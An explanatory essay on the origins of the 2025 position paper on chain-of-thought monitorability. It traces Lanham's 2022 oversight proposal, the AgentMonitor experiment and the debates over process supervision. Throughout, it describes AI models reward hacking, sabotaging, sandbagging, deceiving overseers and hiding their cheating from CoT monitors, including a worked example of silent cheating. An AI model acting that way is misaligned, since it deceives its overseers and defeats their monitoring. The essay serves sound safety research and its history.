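# Who gets credit for the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability

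## The position paper and the question of credit

Some AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a short position paper by 41 researchers, many of them employed by rival AI companies. Published in July 2025, it argues that reading this reasoning can catch a system that is about to misbehave, and that developers could lose this ability through ordinary engineering decisions. It argues for a course of action and reports no new experiment. Its central ideas are older. People had been making parts of the argument in public since at least 2022, in blog posts and research papers and often in different words, so there is no quick answer to who deserves credit for it.

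### Reasoning that people can read

Most of what happens inside an AI model takes the form of activations, long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, Korbak recalled that ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to do all their reasoning in that form. An overseer could have seen what such an agent did, but not its goals or plans. Developers instead built agents out of language models, which Korbak called luck.

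A *chain of thought* (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer or action. At first, users got a CoT by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to a hard question. The model then wrote out a series of steps and often gave a better answer.

A *reasoning model* needs no such request, because its developer has trained it to write a long CoT before answering. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these systems became mainstream after January 2025 and brought large gains on hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. The gains depend partly on how much computation the model uses while answering, so developers have a commercial reason to let their models write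 at length.

Developers can score this training in two ways. *Outcome-based training* rewards only the final result. *Process supervision* rewards or penalizes the reasoning steps, for example for being valid, short or inoffensive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why the difference affects how much anyone should trust a CoT. When a user tells an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, the steps are part of its reply, and its developer has trained the chatbot to give helpful and harmless replies. Outcome-based training doesn't require a reasoning model's CoT to be helpful or harmless, and it favors whatever reasoning helps to reach a high-scoring answer. The CoT may therefore contain things that training would have penalized in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. But Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model often produce both the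 CoT and the answer, so training pressure on the answer can also affect the reasoning.

A *CoT monitor* is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads a reasoning model's CoT and flags signs of misbehavior. In an invented example, a company asks a coding model to repair a program that calculates shipping costs so that it passes twelve tests. After several failures, the model writes in its CoT, "The tests only use these twelve addresses. I could store the twelve expected prices and skip the calculation." It then submits code that passes every test. An engineer who looked only at the test results would think the repair had worked, but the monitor flags the sentence about storing the prices, and the company holds the code back until someone has looked at it.

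Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Korbak and colleagues also list sabotage, such as planting bugs; prompt injection, where a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it is working on; and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Real models have been as explicit as the invented one. Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from CoTs, citing three earlier papers. Each of those papers has at least one of the 41 researchers among its authors.

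*Monitorability* is how far a model's CoT allows a monitor to detect misbehavior. OpenAI uses a slightly wider definition that also covers harmless properties of a model's behavior, and stresses that the result depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Faithfulness* is how accurately a CoT reflects the process that produced the answer. A CoT can be unfaithful in many respects and still be monitorable. The shipping model may have left most of its internal process out of its CoT, but the one sentence about stored prices would still reveal its misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues rely on this distinction. They accept the studies showing that CoTs are incomplete, but maintain that an incomplete CoT can still support a useful layer of safety.

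Researchers were publishing tests of faithfulness by 2023, and Korbak and colleagues describe such tests as a stand-in for measuring monitorability. Those researchers could be considered early contributors to CoT monitoring or people working on a related problem, depending on how strictly one separates faithfulness from monitorability.

### What the signatories argued

Apollo Research's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a web page from Balesni's employer, dates the publication to 15 July 2025. The authors posted a revised version on 7 December 2025. The argument runs to a few pages with one diagram, and draws its evidence from earlier work. It comes down to four claims:

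- Claim A: reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehavior.
- Claim B: hard tasks force today's models to do some of their reasoning in text, which people can by default understand.
- Claim C: training choices or new model architectures could put an end to this.
- Claim D: developers should measure the monitorability of their models and weigh it when they decide what to train and deploy.

Each claim needs a different kind of support. Experiments can test claim A, and OpenAI has since done so with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor with access to the CoT did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitorability was weaker in places, and very low on one task about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Claim B rests partly on the mathematics of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all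 leading language models, and partly on the observation that models tend to use words as people do.

Claim C is a forecast and is harder to settle. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline, but two runs at one company cannot rule out a decline at larger scales, as OpenAI acknowledged. Claim D is a recommendation. A reader could accept the other three claims and still reject it, for instance because they think another safety method deserves the effort more.

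The position paper's 41 listed authors worked at AI developers (including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta), the British government's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and universities. Four other people, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, endorsed the paper. According to a note on its first page, the paper represents the views of the individual authors and not necessarily those of their institutions, and no company committed itself to anything through it.

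### Five kinds of credit

The simplest kind of credit is *priority*, which goes to the first person to state an idea publicly. Researchers in a small field talk to each other constantly, and an idea can go around for a year before anybody writes it down. Outsiders can't check when those conversations happened, so priority favors whoever published first, even though that person may not have been the first to think of the idea.

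Priority also depends on how closely the earlier statement must match the later one. Someone who wrote that AI systems should explain themselves so that people can check them came close to claim A, while someone who proposed an automated tool to scan a model's written reasoning for deception stated it outright. Under a loose standard, the origin of almost any idea moves back by decades, and under a strict one the credit goes to the last person who rephrased it.

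OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anyone who proposed CoT monitoring before then could test it only on models that wrote out their reasoning when prompted. A gap of two or three years between the proposal and a convincing demonstration on reasoning models would therefore be weak evidence that the proposal was vague or that nobody took it seriously.

Whoever names a subject has some influence, usually without meaning to, over which of its contributors later readers can find, and disputes over credit usually give this too little attention. In 2022 the usual term for this subject was *externalized reasoning*, meaning reasoning that a model carries out in written text instead of only in its activations. The position paper still uses the older term for its claim B, the "externalized reasoning property", but its title uses "monitorability". A newcomer who searches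 for the new term will find the literature of 2025 and easily miss what came before.

Companies may do nothing about an idea even when it is well known, well tested and well named. Turning it into requests to developers is separate work, because somebody has to decide what a company could reasonably do and how others could check whether it had done it. "Preserve monitorability" is too vague for a company to refuse. If the request is to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that developers release alongside new models to describe their testing, outsiders can notice when a company ignores it. Other groups can also repeat the requests without repeating the argument behind them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, asked developers for much the same things six months after the position paper.

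Getting 41 people to sign the paper was also a contribution, though their names did not strengthen the evidence for claim A. An AI developer deciding whether to leave its models' reasoning alone has to think about its competitors. If training the CoT to look tidy makes a product more pleasant, a company that holds back may lose customers to one that does this training. Because researchers at several rivals signed the paper, each company can see that people at the others know about the risk, and employees can more easily raise the subject at work. One author publishing alone could have made every point in the paper without having that effect.

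### Why one name is not enough

There are four claims and five kinds of credit, so "who first argued this?" is as many as twenty questions, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same answer.

Claim B is an example of this. For the mathematical part, Korbak and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhiyuan Li and others, who proved that a Transformer with a CoT can solve problems that it cannot solve without one. That result is about computing power, and it takes a further step to conclude that a sufficiently complicated dangerous plan would have to pass through text that a monitor can read. The people who proved the theorem and the people who saw its use for safety could be different, and both have a fair claim to part of the credit.

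Some of the signatories produced the best-known demonstration of claim C before the joint paper. Korbak credits Bowen Baker of OpenAI with showing that monitorability suffers when developers use a CoT monitor to assign rewards during training. This does not settle who made the claim first, because an experiment can confirm a warning that someone else gave years before. For claim D, the joint paper came before the main evidence. The signatories asked for evaluations of monitorability in July 2025, when few existed, and OpenAI published its large set that December.

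Citations hide these distinctions. An author who mentions CoT monitoring in passing will normally cite one paper, and a recent one with a memorable title and many famous names is the convenient choice. That citation then stands for all four claims and every kind of credit, including credit for anything the signatories took from other people.

People who judge or fund research want to know whose work made the difference so that they can support more work like it. The natural test is to ask what would have happened without a given person, but this gives odd results when several people contribute. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently. If either had not done so, the other still would have, so by this test neither made a difference. The opposite problem arises when two contributions are both necessary. If developers needed both an early proposal and the 2025 coalition before they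 would begin measuring monitorability, the proposer and the coalition would each appear to deserve all of the credit.

Game theorists have a standard remedy, the Shapley value, which is the average of what a contributor adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive. In the calculus case, whoever comes first adds everything and the other adds nothing, while in the monitoring case whoever comes second adds everything by completing the pair. Each contributor therefore averages one half in both cases.

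Nobody can give exact numbers for the history of CoT monitoring, but the calculation shows which facts to look for. If the signatories would have arrived at the idea on their own once reasoning models appeared, the earlier writers were more like Newton, who developed calculus before Leibniz did so independently. If the signatories got the idea from those writers, directly or through colleagues, the later work depended on the early proposals. A funder who knows only the joint paper might conclude that progress comes from bringing together senior people at large companies, while one who traced the idea back to a single researcher writing three years earlier might prefer to spend some of the money on unproven people with unfashionable proposals.

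## Who first proposed reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior

Tamera Lanham is the single researcher to credit for claim A. In August 2022 she published a blog post proposing automated tools that would scan a language model's written reasoning for signs of deception and stop the model before it acted. Her post is the earliest known proposal that closely matches the position paper's idea of a CoT monitor. Several parts of her proposal were older, and she had no experiment showing it would work.

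### Written reasoning before 2022

Models wrote out their reasoning before Wei and colleagues coined the term "chain of thought" (CoT) in 2022. In the Stanford AI Lab's history of CoT monitoring, Hase and Potts point to two early papers. Ling and colleagues (2017) had a model write a rationale in ordinary language before it answered a math word problem. Camburu and colleagues (2018) built an "explain-then-predict" model for language-understanding tasks, which wrote an explanation before choosing a label.

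A model can choose the right label for a bad reason. For example, it may rely on the word "not" because sentences containing it usually carried that label in the training data, and it will then fail wherever the pattern breaks. Camburu and colleagues argued that an explanation gives people better grounds to trust that a model chose a correct label for the right reasons. That is already an argument for reading a model's reasoning, but they were concerned about errors. Neither group was looking for misbehavior, and a model that labels sentences has no plan to conceal.

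Hendrycks and colleagues introduced monitoring in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They argued that people must keep monitoring a model after testing, because developers usually test it on a fixed set of cases, which reveals little about rare failures that appear only in real use. In a passage that the Stanford AI Lab history quotes, they added that human monitors would do better if models' outputs "accurately, honestly, and faithfully" represented what the models did and did not understand.

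Dan Hendrycks later signed the position paper, and if a loose match counts, he and his coauthors can claim part of its argument. But the monitors in this passage are people, and the outputs need not contain any reasoning. For example, a model that gave a confidence level with its answer would fit the description.

### Two projects to make reasoning visible

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" could make them easier to understand. The test bed was the text adventure game, in which a player types an action and the model, acting as dungeon master, describes what happens next.

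MIRI wanted human authors to write such stories and to record their thoughts, step by step, as they wrote. The system's operators would see these thoughts, but not the player. In MIRI's sample story, a shout rings out at a school of magic. The thoughts record that a student named Morven is attacking a zombie with fire, and that the player's roommate recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the place on fire.

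The thoughts had to come before the passage and help to produce it. MIRI planned to retrain a model of roughly GPT-3's ability in two modes, one to predict the next thought from the story so far and one to write the next passage from the story and that thought. If this worked, a reader could use the thoughts to predict where the story was heading, and an operator could change the story by changing a thought.

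MIRI guessed that this would take about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, or 30 million words, and that one author would need 20 years to write them. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories, and another $1 million to anyone who could show they were able to produce 100.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on AI systems having human-readable thoughts. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted evidence on how far modern systems could think in a human-readable way. Soares thought GPT-3 might be unable to use the data at all. He also thought training on it might make models more capable, so MIRI first tried to run the project privately, in mid-2021, and announced it publicly only when that went too slowly. MIRI also used the project to look for people who could run projects.

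Readers of the announcement also worried that a model could learn to predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about how the model produced the story.

One team produced a partial story of 266 steps, for which MIRI agreed to pay $5,320. MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes in March 2023 and shut the project down on 31 May 2024, but gave no reason in its notice. A reader had linked to Wei and colleagues' work on chains of thought under the announcement. That work may have removed much of the need for the dataset, since anyone could now get visible reasoning from a large model by asking for it.

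MIRI's announcement comes closest to claim A in a remark about other people's work. Soares wrote that many existing safety proposals already assumed human-readable thoughts, naming Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike. He said the assumption was implicit in the claim that people would be able to inspect an AI's thought process well enough to notice early signs of deception. So the hope of catching deception by reading an AI's thoughts was common among safety researchers by 2021. Soares did not propose a tool for reading those thoughts, and his project did not involve any misbehavior to detect.

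Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, online by April 2022, approached readable reasoning differently. Ought was building an AI research assistant called Elicit and favored process supervision, with hard tasks split into steps that people could understand. To judge whether iron supplements are worth taking, for example, a system might search for studies, discard those that weren't randomized trials or that tested very different people, and summarize the rest. A person can check each step without waiting years to see whether the advice was good. Ought also feared that systems rewarded for results would eventually learn to game the measure of those results. It said that almost none of this was new and gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Christiano and Jon Uesato.

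In one passage, Ought imagined a system in which every proposed action comes with the reasoning for it, and a separate component checks that reasoning and catches errors before they matter. This comes close to describing a monitor, and someone could cite it to move the date of claim A back to the spring of 2022. However, the error caught in Ought's example is a change that would make the system less modular. Ought was explaining how a system made of readable parts might stay that way, and did not suggest watching a language model for signs that it was deceiving its users.

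### Lanham's proposal

In *Externalized reasoning oversight*, Lanham proposed to make a language model think out loud and "use the reasoning itself as a channel for oversight". Models had recently set records on tests of logic and mathematics by writing out their steps, and she thought an overseer could use those steps too. When she posted the proposal, she had been involved in AI safety for less than a year and was taking part in SERI MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers.

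Reading a model's reasoning was attractive because outputs alone cannot show why the model produced them. A model that behaves well because it is waiting for a better moment to seize power gives the same answers as one that is simply helpful. If the model wrote out its reasoning, and that reasoning actually produced its answers, an overseer could tell the two apart. Lanham hoped that this would "defeat deception, power-seeking, and other forms of disapproved reasoning".

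Her plan would work only if developers had tests of whether a model's reasoning was authentic, models that could pass those tests, and a way to oversee the reasoning.

Lanham conceded that her notion of authenticity was vague. She meant it to cover whatever an overseer needs to trust that no objectionable reasoning has gone unseen. *Process Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, lists three requirements in its summary of her proposal: the written reasoning must actually lead to the conclusion, leave out no critical step, and carry no hidden messages.

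An overseer can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose a model writes that a parcel weighs 3 kg, that postage is $2 per kg, and that the total is therefore $6. The overseer changes the weight to 5 kg and lets the model finish again. If it still answers $6, it did not get its answer from the text.

Lanham kept her own list of tests in a separate document to keep it out of the training data of future models, and she broke the link so that readers had to repair the address by hand. She said the tests gave only qualitative evidence and were far from foolproof, even taken together. Within a year she and her colleagues had published similar experiments, in which they cut chains of thought short, reworded them, replaced them with dots and inserted mistakes into them. According to CeSIA, the experiments showed that more capable models often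 relied less on their written reasoning.

One of Lanham's two tentative ideas for building models that pass such tests was to use fewer layers. A language model processes each word in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps it can take in a row without writing anything down. A model with fewer layers would therefore have to rely more on its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues use the same limit to support claim B, but they apply it to existing models and do not propose shallower ones.

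The other idea was to train the model against an adversary, a second system that tries to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through its reasoning. Training would reward the model when the adversary failed. This would give the model less opportunity to settle on an answer early and write the reasoning afterwards for show. Lanham called this far from a complete solution. She also thought such models had to perform about as well as ordinary ones to be a realistic alternative.

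Her account of oversight anticipates the position paper. While a model was in use, automated tools could "scan its reasoning process for elements we don't approve of". She had in mind deception, planning far beyond the task at hand, and the pursuit of things like power and self-preservation, which are useful for almost any final goal. The tools could be simpler than the model they monitored. They would run in real time, before anyone acted on the model's output. If they found something, the developer could block the action and raise an alarm.

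Lanham also suggested training models to reason acceptably by having people rate the reasoning and rewarding the model for good ratings. But she warned that this starts to resemble optimizing against the tool people use to see what the model is thinking, and that it could push the model to obscure its reasoning. She was especially wary of steganography, in which innocent-looking text carries a hidden message. For instance, a model might pass information to itself by choosing between "big" and "large". Lanham still considered training on the reasoning an option if used with great care, whereas some researchers later asked developers to avoid it.

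She called the whole proposal "just a sketch" and invited others to develop it. The post included no trained model, no working monitor and no measurement of how often a misbehaving model reveals its misbehavior in writing. She also didn't ask AI companies to do anything, so the post contains nothing like claim D.

### What readers objected to

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, replied that a dangerous AI might have no incriminating thoughts to find. People have wiped out many species without intending to, through pesticides and deforestation. An AI pursuing an enormous project might do the same to people as a side effect, and the overseer would have to work out on their own that a very complicated plan would end in disaster. Lanham answered that she was trying to address one danger, models that reason in ways people would reject. She wrote that even if her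 approach were wildly successful, AI could still fail in many other ways.

Another participant proposed using a variety of models to look for harmful side effects, all reasoning in readable text to make collusion difficult. Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that overseers don't know which questions to ask, and that asking an AI for those questions is as hard as the original problem.

Wentworth (2022) made the objection the subject of a post on 12 August, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*. Two people who later signed the position paper disagreed with him in the comments. Buck Shlegeris argued that an AI would be much less likely to gain a great deal of power without thinking about its overseers, since they would be trying to notice it gaining power. Rohin Shah pointed out that an AI running on computers that people watch and can switch off has to reject many easy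 plans, such as asking for more resources, because these would expose it. An AI that rejects a plan for that reason is thinking about deceiving people, and an overseer could find that thought.

Wentworth expected AI to be so far ahead of people that it could ignore them, much as someone who knows which official to persuade can ignore a small protest. The disagreement was largely about how powerful an AI has to be before it can ignore human resistance. CoT monitoring would not help in the case Wentworth described, and Korbak and colleagues concede a related point, that some dangerous actions may not require much reasoning.

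Other readers doubted that reasoning could be authentic at all. One wrote that people deceive themselves even in private by inventing respectable reasons for decisions they have already made, and asked why a language model would be different. Lanham replied that good tests should catch reasoning that had played no part in the conclusion. If the tests failed, the design of the system might still help. For example, DeepMind's selection-inference method spreads the reasoning over separate prompts, which might leave less room for a long chain of motivated reasoning. Another reader asked whether testing for authenticity was any easier than the general, unsolved problem of finding out what a model knows.

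One reader also pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to justify, so a model that must justify itself in words may lose out to one that doesn't have to. The same reader predicted that if developers reward a model for correct conclusions, it will do better by packing more information into each word than a person would, and its reasoning will drift away from human language. Three years later, Korbak and colleagues put this kind of drift first in their list of threats to monitorability.

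The most supportive comment came from Ought's chief executive, who posts as stuhlmueller. He strongly agreed that the direction was promising and likened it to Ought's bet on supervising process. He thought the main difference was that Lanham left open training the whole chain of reasoning at once, whereas Ought deliberately avoided it. Ought instead broke a question into pieces and had the model answer each one without the larger context. Each step therefore had to rely on the text produced by other steps, so that text affected the answer. Ought was already building tools to inspect such steps. In one of its examples, a user could open up the question "Did this paper use a placebo?" and look for where the reasoning had gone wrong.

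Lanham and Ought both wanted reasoning that people could oversee, and Ought was further along in designing it. But Ought mainly wanted steps good enough for people to trust the result, while Lanham wanted a way to catch a model that was working against people.

The proposal was specific enough to draw criticism elsewhere. *You won't solve alignment without agent foundations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses externalized reasoning oversight as its example of a plan that would fail with very advanced AI. It describes a possible training process in detail, including a second model that paraphrases the reasoning to destroy hidden messages. It argues that nobody has solid reasons to believe the AI would show its real thoughts, and that a system clever enough to do useful safety research could get around less clever detectors. The second objection applies to any CoT monitor that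 is weaker than the model it reads, including the ones in use today.

### The first working monitor

Fifteen months after Lanham's post, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues from AutoGPT, Northeastern University and Microsoft Research built a monitor and measured how well it worked. They reported the results in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (2023). AutoGPT is an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks by browsing the web, editing files and running code. Its developers wanted to test it on the open internet every day, and they needed a way to stop a test before it did irreversible damage, such as posting a user's private security key online.

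At each step, AutoGPT produced "thoughts", which included its reasoning, a plan and some self-criticism, and then a command. The monitor, called AgentMonitor, was a version of GPT-3.5 with a long prompt. Whenever AutoGPT was about to use the web or the file system, AgentMonitor read the task, some context, the thoughts and the command, and gave the action a safety score from 0 to 100. A score below a set threshold stopped the test.

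One example in the prompt shows how the thoughts could matter. The task is to write the word "Washington" to a file. In its thoughts, AutoGPT instead plans to look up the current head of Amazon on a named website, but its next command opens a different, suspicious address. The example verdict is a score of 15.6.

To test the monitor, Naihin and colleagues took 1,965 outputs from 422 attempts at 29 tasks, ranging from fixing a typo to building an interactive webpage. They read 100 of the outputs, found one off task and none unsafe, and labeled all 1,965 as good. They then wrote 57 bad outputs by hand, 30 unsafe and 27 off task, and replaced 30% of the originals with randomly chosen bad outputs. They used 30% of the attempts to tune the monitor and the rest to test it.

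AgentMonitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs in the test. 82.1% of its alarms were correct, so a little under one in five alarms stopped a harmless action. That is a good result for a simple monitor, but the test was easier than these figures make it look. The roughly 590 bad outputs came from at most 57 originals. Each original appeared about ten times on average, so nearly all of them must have turned up in both the tuning set and the test set. This overlap matters less than it would if Naihin and colleagues had trained the monitor's weights on the examples, because they only chose among prompts and set a threshold. Even so, the test is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch kinds of misbehavior they did not think of.

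The gap for claim A is more serious. People wrote the bad outputs, including the thoughts, so the experiment could not show whether a misbehaving model reveals itself in its own reasoning. It also could not show how much the thoughts helped, because Naihin and colleagues removed parts of the monitor one at a time but never removed the thoughts alone. The closest test withheld AutoGPT's previous response, which contains both the earlier thoughts and the earlier command. That caused the largest drop in overall performance of any removal, with correct alarms falling from 82.1% to 77.4%. Hase and Potts, in the Stanford AI Lab history, credit the paper with finding that reading the CoT improved detection, but these results do not establish that.

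They also call it the first demonstration of chain-of-thought monitoring in practice, which seems fair. An automated system read a model's written reasoning, judged it together with the proposed action, and could stop the action before it was carried out.

Naihin and colleagues did not cite Lanham. They compared their work to the safety rules that biologists adopted for genetic engineering in 1975, and they took their list of threats from a guide to software security. Lanham's post may still have influenced them, but it looks as though they reached the idea independently. If so, someone would have built a monitor that read a model's reasoning by the end of 2023 even if she had never written her post. But they didn't make her argument for building one, which was that reasoning is a good place to look for bad intentions. AutoGPT printed its thoughts next to its commands, and their monitor read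 both.

Researchers did not widely adopt the idea at first. In December 2023, Greenblatt and colleagues published a paper that became a standard reference on monitoring untrusted models. They studied models that cheat on tests of their code, but as Hase and Potts note, they did not monitor the models' CoT. Ryan Greenblatt later signed the position paper.

### Lanham's monitor and the position paper's

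Korbak and colleagues define a CoT monitor in one sentence and say what to do with its warnings in another. Lanham's description is about as long, and readers can compare the two piece by piece.

| Element | Lanham, August 2022 | Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | Automated tools, possibly simpler than the model | An automated system | Yes |
| The material | A language model's written reasoning | A reasoning model's CoT and "other relevant information" | Mostly; the other information is new |
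| The target | Deception, long-range planning, pursuit of power or self-preservation | Suspicious or potentially harmful interactions | In part; the 2025 target is broader |
| The timing | In real time, before any action | Not stated, but early enough to block a response | Yes, by implication |
| The response | Block the action and raise an alarm | Block the response, replace it with a safer action, or review it in more depth | On blocking, yes; replacement is new |
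| The standard for the reasoning | Authentic, so that nothing objectionable goes unseen | Can be incomplete and still useful | No |

Lanham's proposal matches Korbak and colleagues' in the parts that make something a CoT monitor, so on this evidence she has priority for claim A even under a fairly strict standard. Their monitor reads the reasoning of models that did not exist when she wrote, but newer models don't make the proposal new. Their monitor also uses "other relevant information", which Lanham's did not, but AgentMonitor was already reading the task, the command and the contents of files in 2023.

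The wording overlaps too. Lanham wanted models to "think out loud", and Korbak and colleagues write about the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Their name for claim B and the title of her post both include "externalized reasoning". By 2025 both phrases were common among people working on the subject, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone took them from her post.

Lanham and Korbak and colleagues disagree on the last row of the table. Lanham made oversight conditional on authentic reasoning because she wanted stronger guarantees than checking outputs can give. By that standard, the later experiments on faithfulness were bad news. Korbak and colleagues ask for much less, since they accept an incomplete CoT. This lower standard, which is not in Lanham's post, made CoT monitoring usable with the imperfect models that companies had.

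## Who first warned that training could make the reasoning unreadable

Claim C covers several dangers, and different people noticed them at different times. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the principle behind the best-known one in June 2022, and Lanham applied it to written reasoning two months later. OpenAI gave it as a reason for company policy in September 2024 and published the main experiment in March 2025. For much of that time, though, many safety researchers wanted developers to train the reasoning, and they worried about the effects of rewarding only results.

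Korbak and colleagues included both worries in their list of threats. Reasoning may drift away from readable English as developers scale up outcome-based training. Developers may train the chain of thought directly, or affect it by accident when they train something else, such as the final answer. New architectures may let models reason without writing anything.

### How a penalty can teach concealment

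Suppose a developer is training a coding model to make a shipping calculator pass twelve tests. The model gets 10 points whenever the program passes. An honest fix works in four attempts out of ten, so it earns 4 points on average. Storing the twelve expected prices in the program always works, so it earns 10. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model learns to cheat, and it writes about the plan in its chain of thought.

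The developer notices this and adds a CoT monitor to the scoring. The model now loses 8 points whenever its CoT mentions storing the prices.

| What the model does | Average score before the penalty | Average score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Stores the prices and writes about it | 10 | 2 |
| Stores the prices without writing about it | 10 | 10 |

Repairing the code honestly now scores higher than cheating openly, so at first the penalty may work as the developer hoped. But if in one attempt in a thousand the model makes a few general remarks about the code and then stores the prices anyway, that attempt still gets the full 10 points. Training therefore makes silent cheating more common, and over a long run it can replace every other behavior. The model doesn't need any wish to deceive for this to happen, because the penalty only trains it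 to stop writing a particular sentence.

The developer would also struggle to tell whether the model was honest or cheating silently, because the monitor would flag neither. Penalizing the cheating itself would be better, but that requires another reliable way to detect it, and a developer who had one would need the monitor less.

Storing twelve prices takes little thought, so the model can easily leave it out of its chain of thought. Hiding a plan is harder if the model can't carry it out without written reasoning, because it would have to express the incriminating steps in words the monitor doesn't recognize.

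Yudkowsky described the general problem in his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The essay was online by 8 June 2022, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended it while disagreeing with plenty of it. Yudkowsky wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), a commentary named for the practice of training an AI on the output of the tools people use to read its thinking.

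That passage covers any method of reading an AI's thoughts and doesn't mention chains of thought. If a general warning counts, Yudkowsky has priority over Lanham, although one could go back further, to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The credit goes to Lanham if the warning must be specifically about chains of thought. Lanham warned in August 2022 that rewarding a language model for acceptable written reasoning could push it to obscure that reasoning.

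### When training the reasoning seemed safer

Ought had argued for process supervision a few months before Lanham's post, and researchers at three leading AI developers soon published similar arguments. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which compared process supervision with outcome-based training on grade-school math problems. They argued that process supervision favors steps that people understand. Outcome-based training will produce a strategy that nobody can follow if that is the easiest way to score well.

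Their evidence for this was slight. When they took a model trained on worked solutions and added rewards for correct final answers, it gave fewer wrong answers but made more mistakes in its steps, and the increase in mistakes was not statistically significant. They also argued that rewarding outcomes can encourage manipulation. If a developer rewards an assistant for a user's overall satisfaction, the assistant can score better by changing what the user wants. If the user instead rates each action as it happens, later changes in the user's preferences don't affect that action's score, so training doesn't favor causing them.

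In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that restricting training to "process-oriented learning" might be the simplest way to reduce many problems with advanced AI. People would continue to understand the steps that AI systems took, because the systems would have to justify each step to them. People or their proxies would give a system negative feedback if it began to pursue resources or deceive people along the way. Anthropic also said it wanted to find the limitations of the approach.

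OpenAI took a similar view in May 2023, when Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study of process supervision in mathematics. They cited Ought's argument and called process supervision "inherently safer". It also produced better results in mathematics, so developers would not have to give up performance for safety. In its announcement, OpenAI described the benefit as training a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans".

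Geoffrey Irving, a coauthor of the DeepMind study, signed the position paper. So did Bowen Baker, who worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step* and later led OpenAI's best-known experiment on the dangers of training the CoT. Two of the position paper's four endorsers, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, also coauthored *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

They may not have changed their minds. Lightman and colleagues had people judge whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct, and a model that learns to avoid mistakes in algebra has learned something useful. Punishing a model for writing that it intends to cheat is riskier, because the model can stop writing this and still cheat. Anthropic's version included this riskier kind of feedback, so Yudkowsky's and Lanham's warnings apply to it more directly than to the mathematics study.

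In 2023, one of process supervision's critics objected that the name conflated the plan to train an AI on the steps it wrote down with the hope that these steps were the only process going on. The critic argued that an AI might instead work out something dangerous in its activations before it wrote the first step.

### What researchers remember

Readers argued about this history under the position paper's announcement in July 2025. One wrote that the consensus among safety researchers a couple of years earlier had favored process supervision, and quoted the DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI documents as evidence. The commenter said this view went out of fashion mainly because outcome-based training worked so much better, but also because such training had not yet produced the opaque reasoning its critics feared. Models cheated a great deal, according to the commenter, but mostly did so openly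 in their CoTs.

The same reader concluded for claim D that developers, who had crossed the earlier line as soon as it was useful to do so, would probably treat a rule against training on the CoT the same way. The reader thought the position paper had avoided this mistake because it set no absolute rule and instead asked developers to weigh monitorability in their decisions.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's three senior authors, remembered things differently. (Not every copy of the reply includes his full name, but the next writer calls him Rohin.) He recalled that many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid process supervision for safety reasons, to keep training pressure off the chain of thought. He remembered arguing about it with Daniel Kokotajlo, but not whether Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI at the time. At Google DeepMind, Shah thought, perhaps five to ten people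 out of thousands had favored process supervision on safety grounds. He didn't know what people at Anthropic had thought, but doubted that it had been central to their work.

Shah still favored process supervision for long tasks whose results are hard to check, and had recently helped publish an experimental paper on it. He said he would never have objected to outcome-based training for short tasks with answers that a computer can verify.

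The next reply agreed with Shah's memory. Kokotajlo almost certainly wrote it, since it repeats his view, published that March, that either kind of training is interesting to explore alone but mixing them is a bad idea. He wrote that some safety researchers had tried to resist outcome-based training but most had not, and that they had never reached as much agreement as the position paper had just shown.

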